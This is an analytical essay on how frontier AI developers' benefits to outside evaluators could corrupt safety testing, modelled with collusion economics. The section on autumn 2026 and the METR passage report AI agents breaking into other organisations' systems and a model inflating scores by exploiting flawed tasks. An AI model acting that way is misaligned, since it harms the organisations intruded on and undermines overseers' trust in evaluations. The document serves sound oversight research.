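# Side benefits from AI developers to their testers: which a regulator can observe, which it can ban, and which it must design around

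## Who tests frontier AI systems, and what can developers offer them?

A frontier AI evaluation tests one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, or the safety practices of the company that builds it. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier developers. They do most of the testing themselves, but they also bring in outsiders, partly because third parties have good reason to doubt a company's assessment of itself, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). An outside person or organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its practices is called an evaluator or tester.

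The developer usually picks the evaluator and decides how much the evaluator may see. It can also offer evaluators money, further work, early access to new models, jobs, computing credits, or co-authorship of a paper. Any of these can be given for legitimate reasons, but any could in principle reward a mild report. A regulator that plans to rely on outside tests therefore needs to know which benefits it could observe and which it could ban. Some benefits can't be banned without also preventing the test.

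### What a test is

In the simplest kind of test, the evaluator gives a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the answers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that some evaluators want to know what a system can do, in hacking or biology for instance, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody asked for, and others assess the company's safety protocols rather than the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts tests by the claim they can support: that a model has some capability, that its safeguards withstand attack, or that one model does better than another under equal conditions.

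Current models use tools to work through long tasks, so the evaluator also has to supply a "harness", the software that gives the model tools, memory and chances to retry. The harness and the budget of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) can change the result a great deal. OpenAI cites a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

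Scoring also takes judgement. The nonprofit METR measures the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a human would need. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. There is no sign that METR judged wrongly, but a reviewer's decision can halve the result, and an outsider will struggle to tell a careful decision from a slightly generous one. If a tester's goodwill towards the developer matters anywhere, it could matter in decisions like these.

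### When it happens and who reads the result

Many of the highest-stakes tests take place shortly before release. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it had supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unreleased model, since the launch of GPT-4. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model and received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

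The developer sees the test results first. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before the developer decides whether to release a model. The public usually sees a paragraph or two about the results in a "system card", the report that a company issues with a new model, although some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites. Brundage and colleagues write that users, policymakers, investors and insurers also need to know whether the promised safeguards exist. Lawmakers have begun to rely on outside tests as well. Illinois's SB 315, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

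The developer therefore has a lot to lose. If an evaluator finds that a model is very capable at hacking, the developer may have to add safeguards that make the model refuse some requests, which customers notice. If the evaluator finds that the model lies or goes beyond its task, the developer may have to disclose this or postpone the release. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that these companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock-market listings. From here on, "the stake" means whatever the developer gains if an evaluator conceals or softens an adverse finding. A favourable finding is also valuable, since the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to build confidence in safety claims. That confidence depends on readers believing that the evaluator would have reported a bad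 result.

### The evaluators

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide test frontier AI systems. They fall into four groups.

- Nonprofits and independent research groups. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and lives on donations. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit, is to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests (tests of whether a model does as it should) for gaps.
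- Commercial firms. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models.
- Government institutes. The main two are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, as the company reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.
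- Academics and individual experts. Some study models that anyone can use. Others join by invitation: for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try their own biology scenarios on a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Researchers who work this way can test and publish without the developer's permission, though they may still hope for a grant or a job from the developer. Evaluators who need an unreleased model, or a conversation with the engineers who trained it, are in a weaker position because the developer can refuse.

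### How much of the testing comes from outside

The best available count comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It lists all 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 public system cards, and identifies the organisation that carried out each one and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally. Other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, a little over two per card.

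A handful of organisations supply most of the outside evidence that developers cite, and each deals with several of the few companies that can give it access to an unreleased model. In some cases, a developer funds an evaluator that helps test its models. Evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce.

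The study acknowledges that its method captures only what evaluators and funders disclose. It misses undisclosed grants, and a map of funders cannot show job offers or promises of early access. A count of system cards also leaves out tests that developers do not cite. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, another ICML 2026 study, examined 186 release reports by developers and 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, and found the developers' own reporting sparse and often superficial. Release documents therefore contain much less outside testing than the wider literature does, although the testing in those documents is what informs release decisions.

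### Why the matter became urgent in autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* records that most third-party evaluations had never reached developers' live internal systems, so outsiders had little way to check what had gone wrong.

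In September, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work temporarily inside a developer with access to its staff and systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture for the first such engagement. On 29 September, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Its safety controls include an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 16 November, OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each firm's task.

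Critics had reservations about the access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to the company's control over the terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but judged that the arrangement fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

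Embedding testers also changes what a developer can offer them. Apollo's team of six is to spend four months inside OpenAI. Embedded testers see more than those who query a model from outside, and they also get to know the staff, learn techniques few others have seen, and become known to a possible employer.

### What a developer can offer

A side transfer is anything of value, in money or in kind, that an evaluator receives under a private understanding about the report. The table lists the main kinds of side transfer, called channels, with an invented everyday example of each.

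| Channel | What the evaluator gets or hopes for | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and shareholdings | Payment for the test, other business with the developer, or shares that rise with its fortunes | A surveyor takes his fee from the seller of a house and owns shares in the firm that built it |
| The next engagement | A call from the developer when the next model is ready | A garage inspects a taxi firm's cars each year and knows that the firm could go to the garage across the road |
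| Access | Earlier or deeper use of models, data and staff | A film critic sees new releases a week before her rivals, for as long as the studio keeps her on its list |
| Jobs | A post at the developer, now or in a few years | A hygiene inspector visits a hotel whose kitchen he would like to run |
| Grants and credits | Research money, or free use of the developer's models | A shoe company sends free pairs to the running coach who reviews shoes for his club's newsletter |
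| Co-authorship and prestige | A name on a joint paper, or public credit from a famous company | A teacher checks a publisher's new atlas and finds her name on the title page |

Several of these benefits already pass openly between developers and evaluators. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. Accenture and Anthropic ran a joint business group before Accenture became Anthropic's evaluator. As for jobs, Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers.

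An evaluator can refuse one kind of benefit from developers and still accept others. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies whose models it studies. It needs many of those tokens for its tests, but it also uses them for its own research and engineering, where they save it money it would otherwise have to raise.

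### Bribes, conflicts of interest and working relationships

Public argument about evaluators tends to confuse three things. The first is a bribe, where the developer gives the evaluator a benefit in return for a milder report, and the evaluator knows it. A bribe need not involve cash or a written promise. Economists call the private understanding a side contract, and its essential feature is that the benefit depends on the finding.

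An evaluator that stands to gain or lose by a developer's goodwill has a conflict of interest, whatever either of them intends and even if the evaluator has done nothing wrong. METR was unusually frank about its own position in a report quoted by NPR, writing that its work with non-public models and its free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." That is good evidence of an incentive, but no evidence that METR softened a finding.

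The incentive can exist even if the developer wants nothing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker to describe how people who depend on industry's infrastructure face implicit pressure and may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. An investigator would find no offer in such a case, because nobody has made one.

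An honest working relationship consists of the exchanges that a decent test requires. For example, the developer's engineers explain how the model uses its tools, the evaluator reports that a task is broken, and the developer points out a factual error in the draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct such errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. Friendliness is not evidence that a relationship is honest or dishonest. A benefit belongs in an honest relationship if it serves the test and the developer would have provided it whatever the evaluator found.

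The same benefit can fit all three descriptions. Suppose a developer lets a small biology laboratory use an unreleased model in March. The laboratory needs this access to do the test, so it is part of an honest working relationship. If the laboratory's standing also depends on being invited to test the next model in June, it has a conflict of interest. If a manager hints that the June invitation will depend on a "constructive" report in March, and the laboratory goes along, the access has become a bribe, although the files would show the same model, dates and contract.

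OpenAI says that "No payment is ever contingent on the results." If this holds, it rules out the most obvious kind of bribe. But OpenAI still decides which testers to invite next time, and it could base that decision on their results without writing a condition into any contract.

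## How does economics model a secret deal between a tester and the firm tested?

Economists have studied side contracts since the 1980s, and many of them start from a model in Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). The model has three tiers: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who can learn things about the agent that the principal can't observe. In AI testing, the principal is the regulator or the public, the agent is the developer, and the supervisor is the evaluator.

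Tirole (1985), a working paper with the same title, gives as examples a government that relies on its defence department to watch a contractor, a bank that sends an auditor into a firm, and a restaurant owner who depends on the maître d' to watch the waiters. In each case, the party in the middle knows more than the party at the top and can cover for the party at the bottom.

### Who knows what, and when

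In a factory, for example, the company's head office is the principal, a plant manager is the agent, and an inspector is the supervisor. The plant's machinery is either good or poor. Output depends on the machinery and on how hard the manager works, but head office sees only the output.

1. Head office offers one contract to the manager and another to the inspector. Nobody knows yet what state the machinery is in.
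2. The manager learns the state of the machinery. The inspector looks for evidence, and either finds proof of the true state or finds nothing. The manager knows what the inspector has found.
3. The manager produces, the inspector reports, and head office pays them both according to the output and the report.

Once the official contracts exist, the manager and the inspector can make a private one with each other. Head office can't see this contract, so it can't make its own payments depend on it.

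A manager with good machinery can reach a modest output with little effort and let head office believe that the machinery is poor. To get full effort from him, head office has to pay him at least what he would gain by pretending. Economists call this extra pay an information rent. If the inspector proves that the machinery is good, the manager can no longer pretend, and head office needn't pay the rent. In this model, the rent is therefore what the manager has at stake in the inspector's report. A manager with poor machinery has no rent to lose, so he doesn't mind if the inspector proves that the machinery is poor.

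Tirole assumes that the evidence is "hard", meaning that head office can check it. The inspector can hide a maintenance record but can't forge one. He can therefore lie only by reporting that he found nothing, which is also what an honest inspector would report if his search failed. Similarly, an AI evaluator that reports no sign of a dangerous capability may have searched well and found none, or may have left out a transcript that showed one.

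### Why a flat fee isn't enough

If head office could see every payment between the manager and the inspector, it could get honest reports for no more than the inspector's salary. In Tirole's example, an engineer samples a worker's pieces and counts the faulty ones. His employer pays him a fixed salary whatever number he reports, so he gains nothing by lying.

Hidden payments spoil this arrangement. The worker wants a low count and will share his gain with an engineer who supplies one, while the salary gives the engineer no reason to refuse. In Tirole's example, the principal observes only that the pieces arrive, and she goes from learning everything to learning nothing, however much she pays. She would do better not to hire the engineer. Tirole regards this as an extreme case. If the principal later sees something that depends on the true quality of the pieces, she can tie the engineer's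 pay to it. An accident after a model's release could serve the same purpose in AI testing, though it would come too late for the release decision.

OpenAI's rule that payment must never depend on results gives evaluators a flat fee in Tirole's sense. The rule usefully removes any open reward for leniency, but it also means that evaluators earn nothing extra for an adverse finding. If the developer offered a hidden reward for leniency, there would be no payment for adverse findings to counter it.

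Tirole models hidden transfers as money for convenience, but expects most real ones to take other forms because money is too easy to use as evidence. For example, workers can spare a foreman trouble on the shop floor, and a defence contractor can hire the official who dealt with it and justify the hire by citing his talent.

### The condition for an honest report

To calculate how much the principal would have to pay to keep the supervisor honest, let S be the stake and b the cost of a side transfer to the agent. The supervisor may value the transfer at less than b, so let kb be its worth to him, where k, the transfer efficiency, is the value he receives for each unit of cost to the agent. Let w be the extra reward that the principal pays for a report of evidence, compared with a report of nothing.

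The agent won't spend more than the stake, so b can't exceed S. The supervisor will hide the evidence only if the transfer is worth more to him than the reward he gives up, so kb must exceed w. Since kb can never be larger than kS, the two can find no deal that suits them both when

w ≥ kS.

To prevent a secret deal, the reward for reporting must be at least the stake multiplied by the transfer efficiency. Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* models side transfers with this efficiency factor and derives the same reward for a supervisor who can hide hard evidence.

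Suppose the stake is 100. With an efficiency of 0.9, the agent's best offer is worth 90 to the supervisor, so a reward of 90 keeps him honest. With an efficiency of 0.5, a reward of 50 is enough.

Now suppose that the efficiency is 0.5 and the principal offers only 30. Any transfer that costs the agent more than 60 and less than 100 leaves both the agent and the supervisor better off. The agent would pay little more than 60 if it were the stronger bargainer, and nearly 100 if the supervisor were. Bargaining strength therefore affects the size of the bribe but not whether one is possible, so a regulator who discovers a small gift shouldn't conclude that little was at stake.

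Efficiency is usually below one because the parties have to disguise the transfer or make it in a form the recipient would not have chosen. For example, most laboratories would rather have cash than computing credits that work only on one company's models. Cont limits k to values between zero and one, which makes sense for money, but benefits in kind can exceed the upper limit. Giving a small evaluator an early look at a new model may take only a few hours of an engineer's time, yet determine whether the evaluator has anything to publish that year. If such a benefit had an efficiency of 1.5, a stake of 100 would require a reward of 150, more than the developer could gain from silence.

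In the factory, head office also has to decide whether the inspector's proof is worth his reward. The proof spares it the manager's rent of 100, so it saves 10 if it pays the inspector 90, and 50 if it pays him 50. At an efficiency of one, it pays him the full 100 and saves nothing. This reasoning doesn't fully apply to AI. A regulator wants to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon because of the harm that would follow, which could be far larger than the developer's stake. It might therefore sensibly pay for the finding even where a cost-cutting head office would not.

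### What the principal can change

The principal can try to change any of the formula's three terms by raising the reward, shrinking the stake or lowering the efficiency.

A higher reward costs less than it seems to, because the principal pays it only when a test produces evidence. If one test in five does, a reward of 50 costs an average of 10 per test. But the principal needs to be sure that the evidence is genuine, because an inspector who earns 50 for each damaging record will be tempted to fabricate some if he can.

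Shrinking the stake means making the agent care less about what the supervisor reports. In the factory, head office does this by asking for less output from a manager who seems to have poor machinery. A manager with good machinery then gains less by pretending it is poor. In an example worked from Cont's formulas, the machinery is as likely to be good as poor, the inspector finds proof half the time and never makes a mistake, and poor machinery is about 71% as productive as good. When the inspector finds nothing, head office asks a manager with poor machinery for 67% of the efficient effort if the inspector cannot be bribed. If the inspector can be bribed, head office asks for 57% when the transfer efficiency is 0.5 and 51% when it is 0.9.

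The stake falls with the square of that effort. A stake of 100 under the incorruptible inspector becomes about 73 at an efficiency of 0.5, and about 59 at 0.9. The necessary rewards also fall, from 50 to about 37 and from 90 to about 53. But a manager who really has poor machinery then produces less than he should. An AI regulator would face a similar trade-off if it required strong safeguards on every new model, whatever the tests found. Developers would have less to gain from a softened report, but harmless models would carry safeguards they didn't need.

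The efficiency falls when the parties have to use a worse kind of transfer. If a ban on cash forces them to switch from cash at an efficiency of 0.9 to an awkward favour at 0.5, the necessary reward drops from 90 to 50, provided no better channel stays open. The ban can therefore help even if it doesn't stop all bribery. Tirole expected principals and lawmakers to forbid money transfers, and thought other kinds would be harder to curb.

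### Where the friction comes from

So far, the value of k has simply been assumed. Economists give different reasons why a bribe would lose value on its way from the firm to the tester.

Tirole's 1986 article assumes that the supervisor receives the full value of any bribe, and looks instead at his attitude to risk. Suppose that the agent has 100 at stake and the supervisor finds evidence one time in five. To outbid the agent, the principal must make a report of evidence pay 100 more than a report of nothing. She can do that by paying the supervisor 80 when he brings evidence and charging him 20 when he doesn't. On average he receives nothing, because a fifth of 80 equals four fifths of 20. A risk-neutral supervisor, who cares only about averages, will accept this on top of his normal salary, so the principal deters bribery at no extra cost.

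A supervisor who can't bear any loss would refuse. The principal would have to pay him 100 when he brings evidence and nothing when he doesn't, at an average cost of 20, which is as much as his evidence saves her. These are the two extreme cases in Tirole's article. Collusion does no damage if the supervisor is risk-neutral, and it makes him useless if he is infinitely risk-averse.

Most people and organisations lie somewhere in between, and want compensation for a gamble. For small risks, this compensation is roughly

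½ × r × p(1 − p) × S²,

where r measures how much the supervisor dislikes risk and p is the chance that he finds evidence. With r at 0.001, p at 0.2 and a stake of 100, it comes to 0.8. With a stake of 200 it comes to 3.2. Doubling the stake thus quadruples the cost of keeping the supervisor honest, and large stakes are disproportionately expensive to police.

A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could hardly sign a contract that fined it every time it found nothing wrong, but a consultancy as big as Accenture could absorb the losses. The consultancy would be easier to keep honest in this respect, though it may have other business with the developer that makes it harder.

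Tirole (1992), in *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations*, used a simpler model. He assumed that the supervisor and the agent are risk-neutral, that neither can be made to pay out more than they have, and that a side transfer loses some of its value. This is the model with k in it. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, also assumed a cost of side transfers when they applied the theory to a regulated firm, the agency that oversees it, and Congress. They concluded that Congress should respond to the threat of capture with "low-powered" incentives, under which the firm keeps only a small part of any saving it makes. This shrinks the stake because the firm gains less by hiding its true costs.

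They also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, by which they mean regulation under which Congress knows less than the industry does. This is because the evidence in the model is hard, meaning that the agency can hide facts but can't invent them. The only favor it can offer is to stay silent, so only a group that benefits from silence has a reason to bribe it. A developer with a worrying test result has that reason, while a campaign group that wants the result published has nothing comparable to gain from bribing the evaluator.

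In a companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) compared two sets of powers that a regulator might have. Which set is better depends on how much value collusion wastes and how well advocacy groups act as watchdogs at public hearings. An assumption about the amount of waste can therefore determine which institution a theorist recommends, so it would be good to know where the waste comes from.

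Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derived the transfer cost from the supervisor's risk aversion. They showed that the best contract for a risk-averse supervisor is the same as the best contract in a simple hard-evidence model with an assumed transfer cost. That cost depends on the stake, the accuracy of the supervisor's information and how much he dislikes risk. The supervisor receives the whole bribe, and "efficiency" here measures how expensive the bribe is to outbid. Efficiency is zero for a risk-neutral supervisor, because the principal can outbid any bribe for free, and one for an infinitely risk-averse supervisor.

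The value of k may therefore change when a regulator changes something else. A rule that halves the stake also lowers the compensation for risk to about a quarter, so the rule's benefit is larger than the formula gives with a fixed k. By the same reasoning, a law that gives test results more force raises the stake and may also raise the effective efficiency.

Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, found another obstacle to collusion: the colluding parties don't fully know each other's position. Suppose an evaluator suspects a flaw in an AI model but, unlike the developer, can't tell how serious it is. The evaluator then doesn't know how much its silence is worth to the developer, and if it asks for too much, the deal fails. The principal benefits from these failures. In the paper's model, the best supervisor for the principal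 has some information about the agent but not all of it, because a supervisor who knows everything can price his silence exactly, which makes him as useless to the principal as one who knows nothing.

That conclusion would be awkward for embedded evaluators, whose purpose is to learn more, but it depends on bribes losing no value in transfer and on the supervisor being unable to prove his findings. Cont lets transfers lose value and finds that a perfectly accurate supervisor remains useful, and that his word is then worth as much to the principal as hard evidence. The two results differ mainly because of their assumptions about the transfer. The safer inference for a regulator is that deeper access should come with closer monitoring of what passes between the evaluator and the developer.

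### Contracts that leave nothing to gain from a side deal

Theorists in this field rely on the collusion-proofness principle and rarely describe bribes as they happen. The principle holds that if the principal can achieve an outcome with a contract that provokes a side deal, she can also achieve it with one that doesn't, by building the deal's effects into the official terms. She therefore loses nothing by considering only contracts that leave the supervisor and the agent no profitable side deal.

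As a result, nobody in these models takes a bribe. The possibility of collusion still harms the principal, through the rewards she pays and the output she gives up to prevent it. Tirole concluded in his working paper that observed collusion understates the effect of possible collusion, because organisations already restrict their members to prevent it. A lack of scandals among AI evaluators therefore wouldn't show that the risk had done no harm.

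Outside the models, the principle works most easily with money, because a regulator can replace a secret payment with an official one. It can't replace early access to an unreleased model, or a job at the company that built it, since it has neither to give. The principle may also fail when some evaluators are more honest than others. If nine in ten would report honestly without a reward, a reward large enough to deter the tenth from a secret deal still goes to all ten, and the regulator might prefer to risk the deal.

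The models also assume that the parties can enforce their side contract. This is unrealistic, because no court would order a developer to hand over a benefit it had promised for concealing a finding. Economists make the assumption to find the most that collusion could achieve, which Faure-Grimaud and colleagues call an upper bound. Cont describes the same assumption as setting a lower bound on what the principal gets. A regulator's reward that stops an enforceable bribe will also stop one that depends on trust, so a regulator who follows the formula will, if anything, pay too much.

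In practice, promises of this kind rest on repeated dealings, a sense of honour or custom. Tirole gives one reason the supervisor tends to side with the agent rather than the principal. The agent knows what the supervisor found, or at least what there was to find, and can check whether the supervisor kept quiet. The principal has no comparable way to check the supervisor's loyalty. Frontier testing has the same imbalance, since the developer sees the results before anyone else does.

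### How well does the model fit AI testing?

The model differs most from AI testing in who hires and pays the tester. In the model, the principal hires the supervisor, sets his reward and commits to paying it. In AI testing, the developer usually does this, and even the Illinois audit law leaves the hiring to the developer. Government institutes are closer to the model because the state pays their staff, but they work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, so OpenAI still has a say in what they see.

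Tirole shows that it makes no difference whether the principal pays the agent directly or through the supervisor, as long as she can monitor what passes between those two. The public can't monitor transfers between developers and evaluators, so it does matter who pays, and an evaluator's reward for bad news has to come from someone other than the developer. It may come from donors who value frankness, from readers who trust a group with a record of adverse findings, or from a government that might hire the evaluator later. But nobody sets these rewards to match the developer's stake. If a new law triples that stake from 100 to 300, the reward needed at an efficiency of 0.5 rises from 50 to 150, but the value of the evaluator's reputation won't triple too.

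The model also has a single supervisor, while a frontier developer may deal with half a dozen. Overlapping tests can make secret deals easier to prevent. Suppose two evaluators look for the same flaw and each has a 60% chance of finding it. If the first finds it, its silence protects the developer only if the second misses it, which happens 40% of the time. This reduces a stake of 100 to an expected 40, so at an efficiency of 0.5 a reward of 20 is enough to prevent a deal. If both find the flaw and the developer approaches them both, it must divide its 100 between them, and a reward of 25 each is enough.

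This protection fails if the developer already knows that the second evaluator found nothing. The developer can then offer the first evaluator the full value of silence, and the necessary reward goes back to 50. Developers will often know, since they generally see results early. Evaluators also tend to specialise. If one group tests for biological risks and another for deceptive behaviour, each is the only outside evaluator in its field, so adding more groups does little to shrink the stake in any single test.

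#### Findings that need judgement

A transcript of a model breaking into a computer is close to hard evidence, because an evaluator could leave it out of the report but would have trouble inventing it. Many other findings, such as METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, depend on how the evaluator interprets a large set of results.

Cont separates three kinds of information. A supervisor can conceal hard, non-forgeable evidence but can't falsify it. He can falsify forgeable evidence if the agent helps him, as when an auditor works from documents that a manager has selected. If the information is soft, he has no proof either way and can report whatever he likes. When the supervisor sometimes makes mistakes, the principal does best with hard evidence, and does equally well with forgeable and soft information.

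Soft information raises the stake because it lets a corrupt supervisor do more for the agent. With hard evidence, he can at most stay silent, but with soft information he can issue a favorable report. If silence is worth 100 to a developer and a statement that the model is safe is worth 140, the necessary reward at a transfer efficiency of 0.5 rises from 50 to 70. Cont finds that a supervisor with soft information is still useful, but only if side transfers lose some of their value and his signal is accurate enough. An evaluator who uses rough methods and can receive side benefits from the developer with little loss of value meets neither condition.

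Most AI evaluations mix these grades of evidence. The transcripts and scores are fairly hard if the evaluator keeps them, while the conclusion about how dangerous the model is can be quite soft. An embedded evaluator may also depend on logs that the developer's staff selected, which makes part of its evidence forgeable even if the evaluator is scrupulous.

Cont also rules out the supervisor blackmailing the agent. An evaluator with evidence in the developer's favour could threaten to withhold it unless the developer paid. This seems less likely in AI testing as long as the developer can take its next model to another evaluator.

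#### Looking less

A tester can do a developer a favour by agreeing not to look for problems in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to cover a supervisor who accepts a side transfer in return for not monitoring. They call this "ex ante" collusion because the parties agree on it before the supervisor has learned anything. They found that the principal can ignore this collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost.

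Frontier tests, with their large computing budgets and short deadlines, often don't meet that condition. An evaluator that stops early may miss a capability without concealing anything, so an investigator will find no suppressed transcript. The evaluator may equally have stopped because the developer gave it no more time.

A reward for evidence gives the tester a reason to search as well as to report. If extra work costs the tester 5 and raises its chance of finding a flaw from 20% to 40%, a reward of 50 makes the work worthwhile, because the expected reward rises by 10. Under a flat fee, the tester would do the extra work only if it cared about the answer.

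#### Testers with a mission

Many evaluators do care. People who join a nonprofit to reduce the risks of AI would presumably suffer from hiding one, even if nobody found out. The formula can take this into account. If m is what it would cost the evaluator, in its own eyes, to suppress a finding, the condition becomes

w + m ≥ kS.

With a stake of 100, an efficiency of 0.5 and an m of 30, the outside reward only has to be 20. If m is 50 or more, the evaluator will report honestly without any reward. This is the best theoretical case for relying on committed testers, and it is a serious one because nobody else can set w properly.

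Commitment can also make some transfers more efficient. A researcher who would be insulted by a cheque may care a great deal about access to the next model, because it lets her do work she believes in. METR, for example, refuses money from AI companies but uses their free tokens. For a researcher like this, k may be close to zero for cash and high for access. She might also persuade herself that softening a sentence in this report is justified if it lets her catch something worse in the next one, which would reduce m just when the regulator is relying on it.

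## What makes a benefit visible to a regulator, and what makes it bannable?

The condition w ≥ kS treats side transfers as one channel with one efficiency. A frontier developer can benefit a tester through several channels at once, and these differ in how easily an outsider can notice them, prove what they were for, or do without them. Four questions help sort them.

1. Can the regulator see the benefit? A tester's new job at the developer soon appears on a public profile. A promise of early access to the next model may exist only in the memories of two people.
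2. Can anyone prove that the benefit depends on the findings? That takes a contract clause, a message or a witness, because the benefit itself looks the same with or without a condition.
3. Can the regulator remove the benefit without losing the test? An evaluator can work without shares in the developer, but often not without the developer's model.
4. Does the deal hold without a court? No judge will enforce a promise to reward a mild report, so the tester needs some other reason to believe it.

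A benefit is easiest to ban when the regulator can see it and the test doesn't need it. The rule can then forbid the benefit itself, and nobody has to show why the developer gave it. If the test does need the benefit, the regulator can forbid only the condition attached to it, and how well that ban works depends on how well the regulator can prove the condition. Without proof, the regulator would have to take the benefit out of the developer's control. It can ignore a promise if it has good grounds for thinking that no sensible tester would believe it.

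### Seeing a benefit and proving what it was for

Economists call a fact observable if the people concerned can see it, and verifiable if someone can also prove it to a court or authority, so that a rule or contract can depend on it. Suppose, for example, that a researcher tests a developer's model in March, reports nothing alarming, and joins the developer's safety team in September. The regulator can see the job and find out the salary, but it can't see whether the developer would have hired her after a harsher report. She is good at testing models, which would explain the job just as well as a secret deal would.

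Tirole defines a transfer as hidden if the principal can't observe it, or if she observes it but can't use it in court as evidence of a side deal. In his model, both kinds do the same damage because she can't make her contracts depend on either.

Regulators need to treat secret cash payments and job offers differently. Investigators will rarely find a secret cash payment, but a tester who has taken one will struggle to give an innocent reason for it, so a ban can deter testers through the fear of being caught. Job offers are easy to find but are very weak evidence of wrongdoing. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* quotes a 1982 judgement that American conflict-of-interest laws are virtually impossible to enforce unless officials break them flagrantly.

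A regulator doesn't have to establish motive to enforce a rule without exceptions. Tirole argued that organisations come to rely on impersonal rules partly because anyone can check whether staff have applied an absolute rule. A regulator needs only two dates to enforce a flat ban on testers joining a developer within two years of testing its models. But the ban also applies to testers who did nothing wrong, and it deprives the developer of staff who know how to find faults in its models.

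*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) proposes a narrower rule for experts who inspect a firm on a regulator's behalf and may later want to work in its industry. They may take a job at the firm only if they reported evidence against it. The regulator doesn't have to prove why the firm made an offer, because the report and the job are both on record. But the model assumes that experts can't fabricate evidence. An AI evaluator who hoped for a job could usually find some minor fault to report, while one who searched thoroughly and honestly reported finding nothing would be barred from working there.

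### Why a ban moves the deal elsewhere

A developer that wants to reward a tester can combine channels. It will start with the ones that give the tester the most value per unit of cost, and stop when the total cost reaches the stake. To keep the tester honest, the regulator's reward has to match the most valuable package the developer could put together.

The following figures are illustrative arithmetic and describe no real company. The stake is 100, and the developer has four channels:

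- Fees have an efficiency of 0.9 and no upper limit.
- Jobs have an efficiency of 0.4 and are worth at most 20 to the tester, at which point they cost the developer 50.
- Access costs the developer 2 and is worth 10 to the tester.
- Prestige costs nothing and is worth 3.

| Rule in force | Developer's best package, in value to the tester | Reward needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| No bans | Prestige 3, access 10, fees 88.2 | 101.2 |
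| Ban on fees | Prestige 3, access 10, job 20 | 33 |
| Ban on fees and jobs | Prestige 3, access 10 | 13 |

Without any bans, the developer first offers prestige and access, which together cost it 2 and are worth 13 to the tester. It can spend the remaining 98 on fees, which are worth 88.2 to the tester. It has no reason to offer jobs, because each unit spent on them is worth only 0.4 to the tester, compared with 0.9 for fees.

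The ban on fees takes away 88.2, but the necessary reward falls by only 68.2 because the developer recovers 20 by offering the job it had previously ignored. A regulator who studied the market before the ban would have found no jobs given in return for mild reports, and might have concluded that jobs were harmless.

For the same reason, a regulator can't judge a ban by trying only that ban. Banning jobs leaves the necessary reward at 101.2 if the regulator still allows fees, but lowers it by 20 if the regulator has already banned them.

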